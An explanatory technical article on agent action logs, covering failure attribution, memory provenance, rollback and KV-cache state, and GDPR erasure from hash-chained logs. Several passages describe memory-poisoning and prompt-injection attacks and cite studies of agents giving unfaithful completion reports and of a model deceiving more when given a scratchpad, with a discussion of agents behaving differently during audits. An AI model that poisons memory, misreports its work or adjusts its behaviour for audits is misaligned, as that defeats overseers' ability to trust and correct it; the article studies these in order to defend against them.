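Each extra record is small. Shah and Kathrotia's averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte. A million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte, not counting the full text that the records point to. Agents that work from screenshots need hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes of storage per run.

Storing a long log is easier than reading it. An engineer who spent five seconds on each of a thousand records would need 83 minutes to read one run. Researchers have therefore tried to build software that finds the step responsible for a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this as the earliest step whose error ultimately makes the system fail. In the migration example, that would be entry 120. A program that chose entry 122, where the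 missing table first produced an error message, would be wrong. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests whether a trace contains enough information to separate the origin of a fault from its later symptoms.

The best-known benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems in which people have marked the responsible step. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the best of three early methods found that step in 14.2% of cases. *FALAT* (2026), which searches backwards through the dependencies between steps, found the exact step in 46.0% of the runs from automatically generated systems and 29.1% of those from hand-built ones. It identified the responsible agent more often, in 68.0% and 73.0% of cases respectively. *DeFA* (2026) also follows dependencies, and it separately counts answers within one or three steps of the right one, which would still save an investigator most of the reading.

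Newer models still usually miss the step that caused a failure when they are simply asked to go through a trace. *ReCast* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash on Who&When and on the benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. The models found the right step in 11% to 32% of cases. Stronger models are now available and may do better.

Dai and colleagues got much better results on an easier task. Their AI readers named the fault correctly in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. But the runs lasted at most seven minutes, the readers also received the failing test's output and the final code changes, and they had to identify the fault but not the step where it began. They also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's own words. An investigator can use such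 an answer as a lead but has to check it against the log entries.

Fixed rules need less trust and can run on every log. A short program could list each `DROP TABLE` command whose approval does not name the same table, so an engineer would read only those entries. This works only if the approval has a field for the table's name.

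## Connecting the agent's memory to the log

When the log and the memory are stored separately, they can conflict, as entry 120 and the agent's note about the scratch copy do in the migration example. Developers can connect the two by logging every change to the agent's notes, tagging each note with the numbers of the log entries that support it, and letting the agent read the log.

### Logging each change to a note

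If the agent saves a note through a tool call, the harness already logs the text, but explaining later how the note came about requires more information. In their survey of agents' execution records, Wang and colleagues list what should accompany a memory write, including its author, its time, the evidence behind it, the operation that produced it and its earlier versions. They also want the record to distinguish what the agent observed from what it inferred. The log might hold these fields for the false note and its later correction.

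| Field | First note (entry 121) | Correction (entry 123) |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Agent, first session | Agent, second session |
| Operation | Summary of the session | Replacement of a note |
| Previous version | None | Hash of the note in entry 121 |
| Sources | Entries 117 to 120 | Entries 120 and 122 |

As with event sourcing, the agent can still revise its notes as often as it likes, while the log keeps every earlier version.

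An agent with a shell can also change the file without using the memory tool, and the log may then show only the name of a script. The harness can detect such changes by hashing the memory files whenever a session starts or ends and comparing the result with the last logged version. This comparison would not show who made an unexplained change, but the harness could log the change and warn the next session.

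Few memory systems do this themselves. Among the systems Wang and colleagues reviewed, support for writing and retrieving memories was common, but none fully handled conflicts between memories or checked memories against evidence. Separate security software did more of this, but it tracked how a memory was used during one run and did not keep a history of it across sessions.

### Tracing a note back to outside text

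*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory store that keeps a history of its entries. Its software signs each entry with the writer's key and adds the entry's hash to a Merkle tree. Each entry also lists its parents, the earlier entries that were in the model's context when it wrote the new one. Deleting an entry adds a marker with the reason and leaves the original hash in the tree.

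A note needs the list of parents because its signature shows who wrote it but not where its content came from. If the agent reads a web page that recommends deleting backups after every migration and saves the advice in its own words, the note will have the agent's valid signature, just as a summary of the engineer's instructions would.

MemLineage therefore gives every entry a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (from an outside source). An attribution program estimates how strongly each parent *p* influenced the new entry *c*, as a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1. The new entry takes the worst level among the parents whose weight is above a threshold τ:

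trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }

If the web page has level 3 and a weight of 0.9, the note also gets level 3, and so does any later note that draws heavily on the first note. If the agent tries to delete a backup because of that note, the software can block the deletion, ask the user, or remove the note from the prompt and let the agent try again.

The estimate of influence is the weak point. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the weight started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each rewriting, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and then 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the link between the fourth and fifth notes does not count. MemLineage treats an entry with no strong parent as trusted, so the web page's advice would become trusted on the fifth rewriting. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of 0.1 or less for chains of that length, and note that developers can make "untrusted" the default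 instead. Counting every entry in the context as a full influence would avoid lost links, but everything the agent wrote while a web page was in its context would then count as untrusted.

MemLineage blocked all three kinds of memory attack in the main test, while signatures alone blocked one. That test used scripted attacks and scripted weights, so it shows only that the rule works when the weights are good. In a test with a real model on six banking tasks, one attack succeeded without any defence. When the set-up was made deliberately vulnerable, all six attacks succeeded without MemLineage and none succeeded with it.

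Lineage would not have exposed the false note about the scratch copy. No outside text influenced the note, so it would have kept a good trust level. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the note with the events it describes.

### Checking a note against the entries it cites

If each statement in a note includes the number of a log entry, a program or a person can check whether that entry supports the statement. The note in entry 121 contains three claims about the past.

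| Claim in the note | Entries cited | What they contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Addresses now in their own table" | 118, 119 | A new table and 48,210 added rows | Supported |
| "Scratch copy removed" | 120 | `DROP TABLE customers` | Contradicted |
| "Migration completed" | 118 to 120 | Three successful commands | Not established |

A simple program could catch the second claim by comparing table names. The third is harder to catch because all three commands succeeded. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, cautions that a completed entry in a log of effects does not show that the workspace reached the intended state. To support "Migration completed", the note would have to cite a later check, such as a count of the rows in both tables. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites Hasan and Biswas, who similarly recommend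 tying agents' status reports to command traces, changed lines and checks of the system's state.

Checkers should verify claims of completion first. In the part of *AgentSWE* where agents built or improved other agents, the record did not support nine of the final reports, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In several of the nine, the agent had vouched for code whose final version never ran. A note that cites a passing test should therefore also give the hash of the tested file, so that a checker can tell whether the agent edited the file afterwards.

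The harness should supply the entry numbers, or at least verify them, because a model can cite the wrong entry and an attacker can plant a false citation. Shah and Kathrotia report that in the replay study by Kekatos and colleagues, one planted line of text defeated a simple provenance check on most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool result to a call that the harness had issued prevented this.

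### How often citations support a memory

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, tested citations on a larger scale with a method called DerivAudit. They took 400 unedited memories that two memory-writing programs produced from two public collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium. They judged each memory first against only the passages the program had cited, then again with up to 12 more passages from before the memory was written. A memory counted as supported only if the history supported every part of its meaning, including when something happened and what caused it.

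| Result | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the cited passages | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Cited passages insufficient | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of the insufficient cases that wider history supported | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Supported after adding wider history | 79.5% | 77.0% |

Most memories with inadequate citations were therefore valid, but the program had failed to cite all the evidence. A harness that deleted every note with a weak citation would lose a lot of good information. However, between 17% and 21% of the memories remained unsupported even with the wider history. In one example, a woman in the conversation hoped to set up a sports academy, but the memory described her as "actively building" it.

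Liu and Zhao then asked three language models to decide which memories to accept. Depending on the model and the method, they accepted between 59.0% and 89.7% of the 78 unsupported memories. Showing the models more history helped them keep valid memories. Gemma accepted 95.5% of valid memories with incomplete citations, up from 58.0%. But the extra history also made Gemma and Llama accept more unsupported memories, perhaps because a false combination looks more plausible when each of its parts is true.

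Stricter checking led some models to reject valid memories. When the researchers asked the models to confirm four additional details, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance of valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, and Llama's fell from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's hardly changed.

Models produced most of the labels in this study, although human reviewers agreed with 96.0% of a sample. The models were mid-sized and open, and stronger models may judge better. The memories came from conversations, where support for a claim is often open to interpretation. An action log contains exact commands, so a fixed rule can check some claims against it without a model.

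A harness would do better to mark a doubtful note as unverified than to delete it, because wrongly deleting a note can do as much harm as keeping a false one. In Liu and Zhao's tests, a distorted memory raised the rate of wrong answers by 84 to 93 percentage points compared with a correct one, and removing a valid memory that the question depended on raised it by 93 to 99.5 points.

When a program rewrites a memory, the new version should still cite the original log entries, not just the previous version. Liu and Zhao found that as programs repeatedly merged and rewrote memories, they more often changed whether an event was described as planned, uncertain or real. With Qwen, the rate of these changes rose from 12.0% when the program first wrote the memories to 92.6% by the fourth round. Other conditions changed between rounds too, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. The original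 entries must also remain available, and Shah and Kathrotia would keep any part of a session's history that a memory draws on for as long as the memory exists.

### How much of the log the agent should read

The agent could do some of this checking itself if it had access to the log. Letting it read entries does not weaken write isolation, since it still cannot change them. The choice is mainly between three levels of access.

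| Access | In the migration example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent relies on its notes, and the harness or an engineer has to find the mistake | It may build on a false note for a long time |
| Filtered | The agent can request the commands, results and approvals from its own job, but not the full text of web pages | The filter may remove something it needs |
| Full | The agent can search every entry, including downloaded text and other sessions | It may follow hostile text, or learn about audits and other people's data |

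The strongest reason to let an agent read the log is recovery after a crash. If the harness fails between sending `DROP TABLE customers` and receiving the reply, the log holds a command without a result. An agent that can read that entry can check whether the table still exists before trying again. In Anthropic's hosted service, the harness can alter events from the log before passing them to the model, so developers can add a filter there.

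With access to the log, the agent could also have looked up entry 120 in its second session before starting on the sign-up form, and corrected the note without waiting for the form to fail.

One argument against letting the agent read the log is that the log preserves everything the agent read, including planted instructions. An engineer can delete a poisoned note from memory, but the web page that caused it is still in the log as a tool result. If the agent reads that entry in a later session, the instructions enter its context again. A filter could return the page's address and hash instead of its text, or show the text with a warning about its source. The warning protects less because the model might ignore it.

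DeChant objects more generally that knowledge of its own past makes an agent more capable in ways people may not want. An agent that deceives someone over a long period has to remember both what it did and what it told people. DeChant cites an early experiment in which GPT-4, put under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived strategically about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. An agent could also learn when safety audits take place, or what they cover, and behave differently for them. DeChant adds that an agent's own history is the easiest kind of information to keep from it, because that history is not on the internet.

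These are reasons for caution, but DeChant did not test them on agents with logs, and a scratchpad is very different from an audit trail. Withholding the log from an agent also achieves little if the agent's own notes describe the same events. The argument for withholding it is more convincing for entries the agent doesn't need to see, such as which sessions an auditor inspected and which rules a monitoring program applied. A company can keep those entries in a separate log and let the agent read the commands and results of its own job.

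An agent with access to the log can still be inaccurate. In the file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues, agents gave misleading reports even though the results of their own tool calls were in their context. A company that relies on an agent's note should therefore have the harness compare it with the log, even if the agent could have made the comparison itself.

### Undoing an action without erasing it

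When an agent makes a mistake, an engineer may want to return the whole job to an earlier point. Suppose she uses a database backup to restore the state just before log entry 120. The restore should revert most of the stores but leave the log unchanged.

| Store | After the rollback |
|---|---|
| Database | `customers` is back, and the new `addresses` table remains |
| Agent memory | The notes from entries 121 and 123 are gone |
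| Transcript sent to the model | It ends with entry 119 |
| Model's cache | It matches the shortened transcript |
| Action log | Entries 117 to 123 remain, and entry 124 records the rollback |

Entry 124 would name the engineer, the point she returned to and the saved version of each store she restored. Shah and Kathrotia would also have it list any effects outside the harness that had already happened. If the agent had e-mailed customers about the change, a rollback could not recall the messages, and any apology would be a new action with its own entry. A program that works out the current state of the job can skip entries 120 to 123, but an auditor counting deletions still has to include entry 120 because the deletion happened.

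Restoring an earlier state must not roll back the record of approvals either. If the restored state showed the approval for migration 42 as unused, the agent could use it for a second deletion. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which agents that retried or resumed after a crash carried out one approved action several times, even though each permission token worked only once. The researchers prevented this by keeping a permanent count of how often the agents had used each approval.

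Restoring the agent's memory is a newer idea. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey by Ding and colleagues offer any kind of rollback. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of the entire memory after every write. A user can ask in ordinary language to undo something, and the system can restore the right version. After a rollback, its answers and summaries scored about 10 percentage points higher than those of the best alternative that did not restore whole snapshots.

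Fully restoring the agent's memory also removes the note about its mistake. The agent returns to the step before entry 120 with the same information it had the first time, so it could delete the same table again. The harness can avoid this by adding a short warning from the log to the restored memory, such as "An earlier attempt at this step deleted `customers` instead of `customers_tmp`". If hostile text caused the mistake, the harness should write the warning from fixed fields and leave that text out.

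### State left behind in the model's cache

A rollback can also miss the key-value cache (KV cache), which most developers never look at. As a model processes a prompt, the server computes intermediate values for each token and can save them in this cache so that the next call doesn't have to process the same text again. If an application deletes some turns from the transcript but keeps using the old cache, the model still acts on the deleted turns.

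*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured the effect with an agent that had to send a confidential file to a company's finance desk, the only approved recipient. In an abandoned branch of the work, the agent had come across text naming a different recipient, controlled by an attacker. The application removed that branch from the transcript. The researchers then gave the model the same new text with the old cache and with a cache rebuilt from the shortened transcript.

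They tried nine variants on each of seven open models. The file went to the attacker in 25 of the 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. Since the new text was identical, only the cache can explain the difference. When they replaced the attacker's name in the abandoned text with neutral words of the same length, all 25 failures disappeared.

The 25 failures were unevenly spread across the models. Two models failed in all nine variants, two failed in some, and three never failed, so the overall rate of 40% is a poor guide to any particular model. Planted text that merely mentioned a recipient, without giving an order, caused 7 of the 25 failures.

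An engineer who inspected the request at the time of the decision would have found no trace of the attacker, because the application had removed the name. An action log that kept the abandoned branch would still contain the name. But to connect that branch to the later decision, the log would also have to record that the model was still using the old cache.

The problem arises only when an application keeps a session's cache through a rollback. Some servers, including the widely used vLLM, are not affected because they reuse cached values only for text that is in the new request. Zhang and Yang do not know how commercial providers' hidden caches behave, but they reproduced the failure with the ordinary cache-reuse method of a popular programming library and with the official rollback feature of LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. LangGraph restored the transcript correctly, but it does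 not guarantee anything about the cache.

Shah and Kathrotia told the model to distrust rejected content in 45 cases, which reduced the failures from 25 to 14. Restoring the cache worked every time, whether they rebuilt it, cut it back to the rollback point or loaded a saved copy. They therefore put the cache's identifier in the rollback entry. If a provider hides its cache, they have the harness record this and resend the shortened prompt without any saved state.

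## Deleting personal data from a log that cannot be edited

An action log that keeps every command in full also keeps the personal data in those commands. Suppose that, a week after the rollback, a customer tells the company she has moved, and the agent updates her address. She later closes her account and asks the company to erase her data. The company removes her row from the database, and the agent deletes its note about her.

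| Entry | Action log |
|---|---|
| 125 | Approval: engineer permits the agent to correct addresses |
| 126 | Tool call: `UPDATE addresses SET street = '14 Mill Lane' WHERE customer_id = 20417`. Result: 1 row changed |
| 127 | Tool call: create `/memories/moves.md` with the text "Customer 20417 now lives at 14 Mill Lane. Check her next invoice." Result: file created |
| 128 | Tool call: delete `/memories/moves.md`. Result: file deleted |

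Her address is gone from the database and from the agent's notes, but the log still contains it twice. Entry 126 has it because the agent put it in a command, and entry 127 has it because the harness logs whatever the agent writes to its memory. If the company blanked out the address in both entries, the hashes stored in entries 127 and 128 would no longer match. The checking program would report tampering because it can't distinguish an honest redaction from a forgery.

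### Keeping only a hash in the chain

The company can avoid this by planning for deletion before writing the first entry. In the Agent Flight Recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues split each event into a payload, which is the full content of the action, and a short record. The record contains the event's number, a hash of the payload, the hash of the previous record, and a few plain details such as the tool's name and the time. Only the records go into the hash chain and the Merkle trees, while the payloads go into a separate store.

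If *m*ᵢ is the payload of event *i* and *r*ᵢ is its record, then

*r*ᵢ = (*i*, time, tool, *H*(*m*ᵢ), *H*(*r*ᵢ₋₁))

Deleting *m*ᵢ does not change *r*ᵢ, so it does not change any later hash. Suppose the company deletes the payloads of entries 126 and 127 and adds entry 129 to record the deletion. The table compares this with editing a log whose entries contain their payloads.

| Check | Address blanked out inside the entries | Payloads deleted from a separate store |
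|---|---|---|
| Does entry 126 hold the hash of entry 125? | Yes | Yes |
| Does entry 127 hold the hash of entry 126? | No | Yes |
| Does entry 128 hold the hash of entry 127? | No | Yes |
| Does entry 129 hold the hash of entry 128? | Yes | Yes |
| Do the payloads of 126 and 127 match their hashes? | Not applicable | Missing, as entry 129 explains |

Any Merkle roots that outsiders hold would also still match, because they cover only the records.

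An investigator could still see when the agent called the database tool, but not what command it sent. If the agent had overwritten the wrong customer's address, the proof would be gone. The recorder can limit this loss by storing the values apart from the command. The text `UPDATE addresses SET street = ? WHERE customer_id = ?` doesn't identify anyone, so the company could keep it and delete only the two values. If a query returns 500 customers, the recorder should store and hash each row separately. Otherwise, deleting one customer's data would also destroy the evidence about the other 499.

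The company cannot later delete the plain details in the record, so they should not include the customer's number. The engineer who gave the approval also has data protection rights, so her name belongs in the payload.

### Why the hash needs a secret

Deleting the payload leaves its hash behind, and anyone can test guesses against a plain hash. A modern graphics card can hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers in seconds and find the one that matches. Possible addresses are harder to list, but someone with an old copy of the customer table would have only 48,210 to try. Hashing the whole command, as Sharif's draft format does, adds little protection because a command's wording is predictable.

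The remedy is to replace *H*(*m*ᵢ) with a keyed hash, HMAC(*s*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ), where *s*ᵢ is a long random secret. The recorder stores the secret with the payload and deletes both together. After that, someone who guessed the right address could not confirm the guess. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for identifiers in audit records, with the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store.

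The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, gives similar advice for blockchains. According to its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), a plain hash does not generally protect personal data well enough on a public blockchain. A keyed hash also counts as personal data, but once the secret key is deleted, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original text, provided the hash function remains secure and nobody has leaked the key.

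Each payload needs its own secret. If the company used one secret for the whole log, destroying it for one customer would leave the company unable to check any other payload.

Keyed hashes also remove some evidence. Suppose the agent's supplier has a copy of the payload of entry 126 but not the entry's secret. The supplier could use a plain hash to prove that the copy was genuine even after the company had deleted the original, but it could not do this with a keyed hash. The proof depends on the same link between the hash and the text that compromises the customer's privacy, so the company cannot break that link to protect the customer and still keep the proof.

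The EDPB also describes cryptographic commitments, which bind a company to a text without revealing it. If a commitment is "perfectly hiding", no amount of computing power can recover the text from it after the company deletes the text and the random value used to make the commitment. This extra protection is most useful on a public ledger, where values may outlast the security of today's hash functions.

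### Destroying the key instead of the payload

The company may be unable to delete every copy of a payload, because some may be in old backups, in write-once storage that will stay locked for years, or with the supplier. If the recorder encrypts each payload with a separate key before making copies, the company can make every copy of a payload unreadable by destroying its key. The records and the other payloads remain usable.

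To erase personal data by deleting its encryption keys, the company must keep the keys in storage that it can erase. It must also control backups of the keys, because anyone with a surviving copy could still decrypt the data.

Destroying the key leaves the encrypted text in the log, so the protection may not last. The EDPB warns that a future advance could let someone decrypt the text, and that destroying the key achieves nothing if somebody has already copied it. If a log has no end date, the EDPB expects even perfectly implemented encryption to become obsolete eventually.

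### Keys that the company can compute again

The Flight Recorder encrypts payloads, but its keys make it hard to erase just one. It starts from a master secret and uses HKDF, a standard function for deriving keys, to compute a key for each batch *t* and then a key for each event *i* in the batch:

*K*ₜ = HKDF(master, *t*)

*k*ₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(*K*ₜ, *i*)

Bindschaedler and colleagues chose this design for audits. The company can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand, and the auditor cannot use them to work out any others. But anyone with the batch key can compute all the event keys in that batch.

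If the company destroys only the key for entry 126, it erases nothing, because it can compute the same key again from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say the company must destroy the batch key or re-wrap the key material (encrypt it again under a different key). By the first formula, destroying the batch key is not enough either as long as the master secret exists.

To erase one payload from a log of 10,000 events in batches of 100, the company could save the 99 other event keys from that batch and the 99 other batch keys under a new secret, then destroy the old batch key and the old master secret. The 198 saved keys would take up about 6 kilobytes, but the company would have to repeat the procedure without mistakes for later requests.

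A simpler design gives each payload an independent random key. A million 32-byte keys take up 32 megabytes, and destroying one has no effect on the others. However, the company has to protect a growing collection of keys instead of a single secret.

The records also contain a hash of the unencrypted payload, and Bindschaedler and colleagues do not mention using a secret to compute it. If the hash uses no secret, someone could still test guesses at a short, predictable payload by hashing them, even after the company had destroyed every encryption key.

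### Tombstones and end dates

Engineers call an entry such as 129 a tombstone. It records for the checking program that the company deleted a payload on purpose, but adding it does not delete anything. The EDPB accepts that a company can sometimes correct inaccurate data by adding an entry that cancels the earlier one. Where the law requires erasure, the company also has to remove the data or make it anonymous.

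None of these methods removes the records themselves, which accumulate for as long as the chain continues. The EDPB does not accept the lifetime of a blockchain as a retention period by default, so a company that wants to keep personal data that long has to justify it. A company can limit how long it keeps records by ending its chains on set dates. If it starts a new chain each month and deletes the old one, with its payloads, six months after closing it, each entry will last between six and seven months. With yearly chains, some entries would last 18 months.

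The first record of a new chain can hold the last hash of the old one, so an auditor can check that the company did not skip a chain. After the company deletes the old chain, that hash shows only that the chain existed. If the company still needs entry 120 for a dispute, it can keep that entry and its Merkle proof and delete the rest.

Deleting a whole chain is much harder when many organisations hold copies. In a response to the EDPB's draft guidelines, Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected that the EDPB had overlooked the immutability of blockchains by suggesting that a company might have to delete an entire chain. The final guidelines still mention this possibility for systems that were not designed to allow deletion. The objection barely applies to a log on a company's own servers, because the company can delete the chain by deleting some files.

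### Redaction in a memory store

Anthropic's memory stores make deletion much easier, because developers can use a command to redact old versions of a note. The stores also record who performed an operation, even if that user or session no longer exists. The company in the example should delete the note and redact its old versions, which may still contain the address.

Redacting the note history does little harm because that history exists mainly to help developers trace and restore notes. In an action log, the same power would let an administrator redact entry 120. Redacting the note would not change entries 126 and 127, which are in a different store.

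### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to erasure, but only on certain grounds. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six:

- the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose;
- the person withdraws consent and no other legal basis applies;
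- the person successfully objects to the processing, or objects to direct marketing;
- the organisation processed the data unlawfully;
- another law requires erasure;
- the organisation collected the data from a child, with consent, through an online service.

The organisation can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal obligation or official task, public health, archiving or research in the public interest, or legal claims. For an action log, the exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims are the most relevant. For example, EDPB (2026), a report on the blockchain guidelines consultation, notes that EU financial rules require some firms to keep customer data for at least five years.

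The company in the example might need entry 120 to defend itself against customers whose records it lost. It would have a weaker case for keeping the address in entry 126, which is unrelated to that accident. The company has to show that an exception applies to the particular data, so a general wish to have complete logs would not be enough. Some of the 764 organisations in the EDPB's survey had treated the exceptions as automatic. While the company considers a request, it can restrict access to the payload instead of deleting it.

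The EDPB's blockchain guidelines apply only partly to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, although the EDPB suggests their safeguards could be useful there too. It does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. It expects companies to design for erasure from the start, and to consider other technology if they don't need a blockchain's strong integrity.

### Whether destroying a key counts as erasure

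EU guidance does not settle how to delete personal data from a log that cannot be edited. Under the blockchain guidelines, a company can sometimes meet its obligations by making data anonymous, and deleting information held outside the chain may achieve this. The guidelines also describe how destroying a key makes encrypted data unintelligible, but they still treat encrypted personal data as personal and advise against putting it on a blockchain.

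The advice on hashes is not entirely consistent either. One passage recommends a keyed hash for proving that data existed, while another advises against putting any hashed personal data on the chain. During the consultation, some respondents asked the EDPB to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant, but it declined.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation, provide a possible test. Data is anonymous if the likelihood of identifying someone is insignificant, even if it is not zero. The result can differ between organisations, and access to a decryption method that somebody else controls can make a person identifiable. Encrypted data might therefore pass once every copy of the key is gone, but fail if a cloud provider still has a copy the company could obtain. Data that passes today may become personal again as technology improves.

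Even passing this test might not satisfy Article 17. The draft explicitly gives no guidance on laws that require a company to erase the original data. Bindschaedler and colleagues present key destruction as a practical mechanism but do not claim that it satisfies the GDPR.

The safest course is to delete the payload, its secret and its key wherever the company can. Destroying the key is an additional measure for copies the company cannot reach, preferably with a set date for deleting them too.

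### Who should be able to delete a payload

Separating the payloads from the chain creates a new way to destroy evidence. An agent that could delete payloads or keys could make entry 120 unreadable without changing the log. Write isolation therefore has to cover the payload store and the key store as well as the records.

A manager could also abuse the company's genuine erasure procedure by claiming that entry 120 contained personal data and having its key destroyed. The company should require two people to approve each deletion, one of them from outside the team that runs the agent. The EDPB recommends involving legal or compliance staff when an organisation refuses or postpones a request, and those staff could also check that a proposed deletion goes no further than necessary.

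If the supplier has an encrypted copy of the log but only the company has the keys, the company can still destroy the evidence alone by deleting the keys. If both have the keys, neither can destroy the evidence alone, but both must delete their copies of the relevant key to erase a customer's data. The company would then have to tell the supplier about the customer's request and confirm that the supplier had deleted its copy. A contract can set a deadline for this.

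Each deletion needs its own log entry because a payload may also be missing through a disk failure or a cover-up. Entry 129 might contain:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Payloads deleted | Entries 126 and 127 |
| Reason | Erasure request 318, data no longer needed |
| Approved by | References for a privacy officer and an engineer |
| Method | Payloads, secrets and keys deleted from the main stores |
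| Copies remaining | Encrypted backup, due for deletion on a stated date |

The deletion entry should not repeat the address or name the customer. The company can keep the deletion request in a separate file with its own retention period. An auditor can compare the missing payloads with the deletion entries and investigate any that have no explanation. If the company recorded privacy as its reason for deleting the payload `DROP TABLE customers`, the auditor should ask why, since the command contains no personal data.

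The recorder should write one entry before the deletion starts and another when it finishes. If the company restores the payload store from an old backup after a system failure, the customer's address will come back with it. Half of the authorities that responded to the EDPB's survey raised concerns about erasure in backups, and the EDPB advises organisations to keep track of past requests and apply them again after a restore. A program can do this by reading the deletion entries and deleting the same payloads again before anyone uses the restored system.
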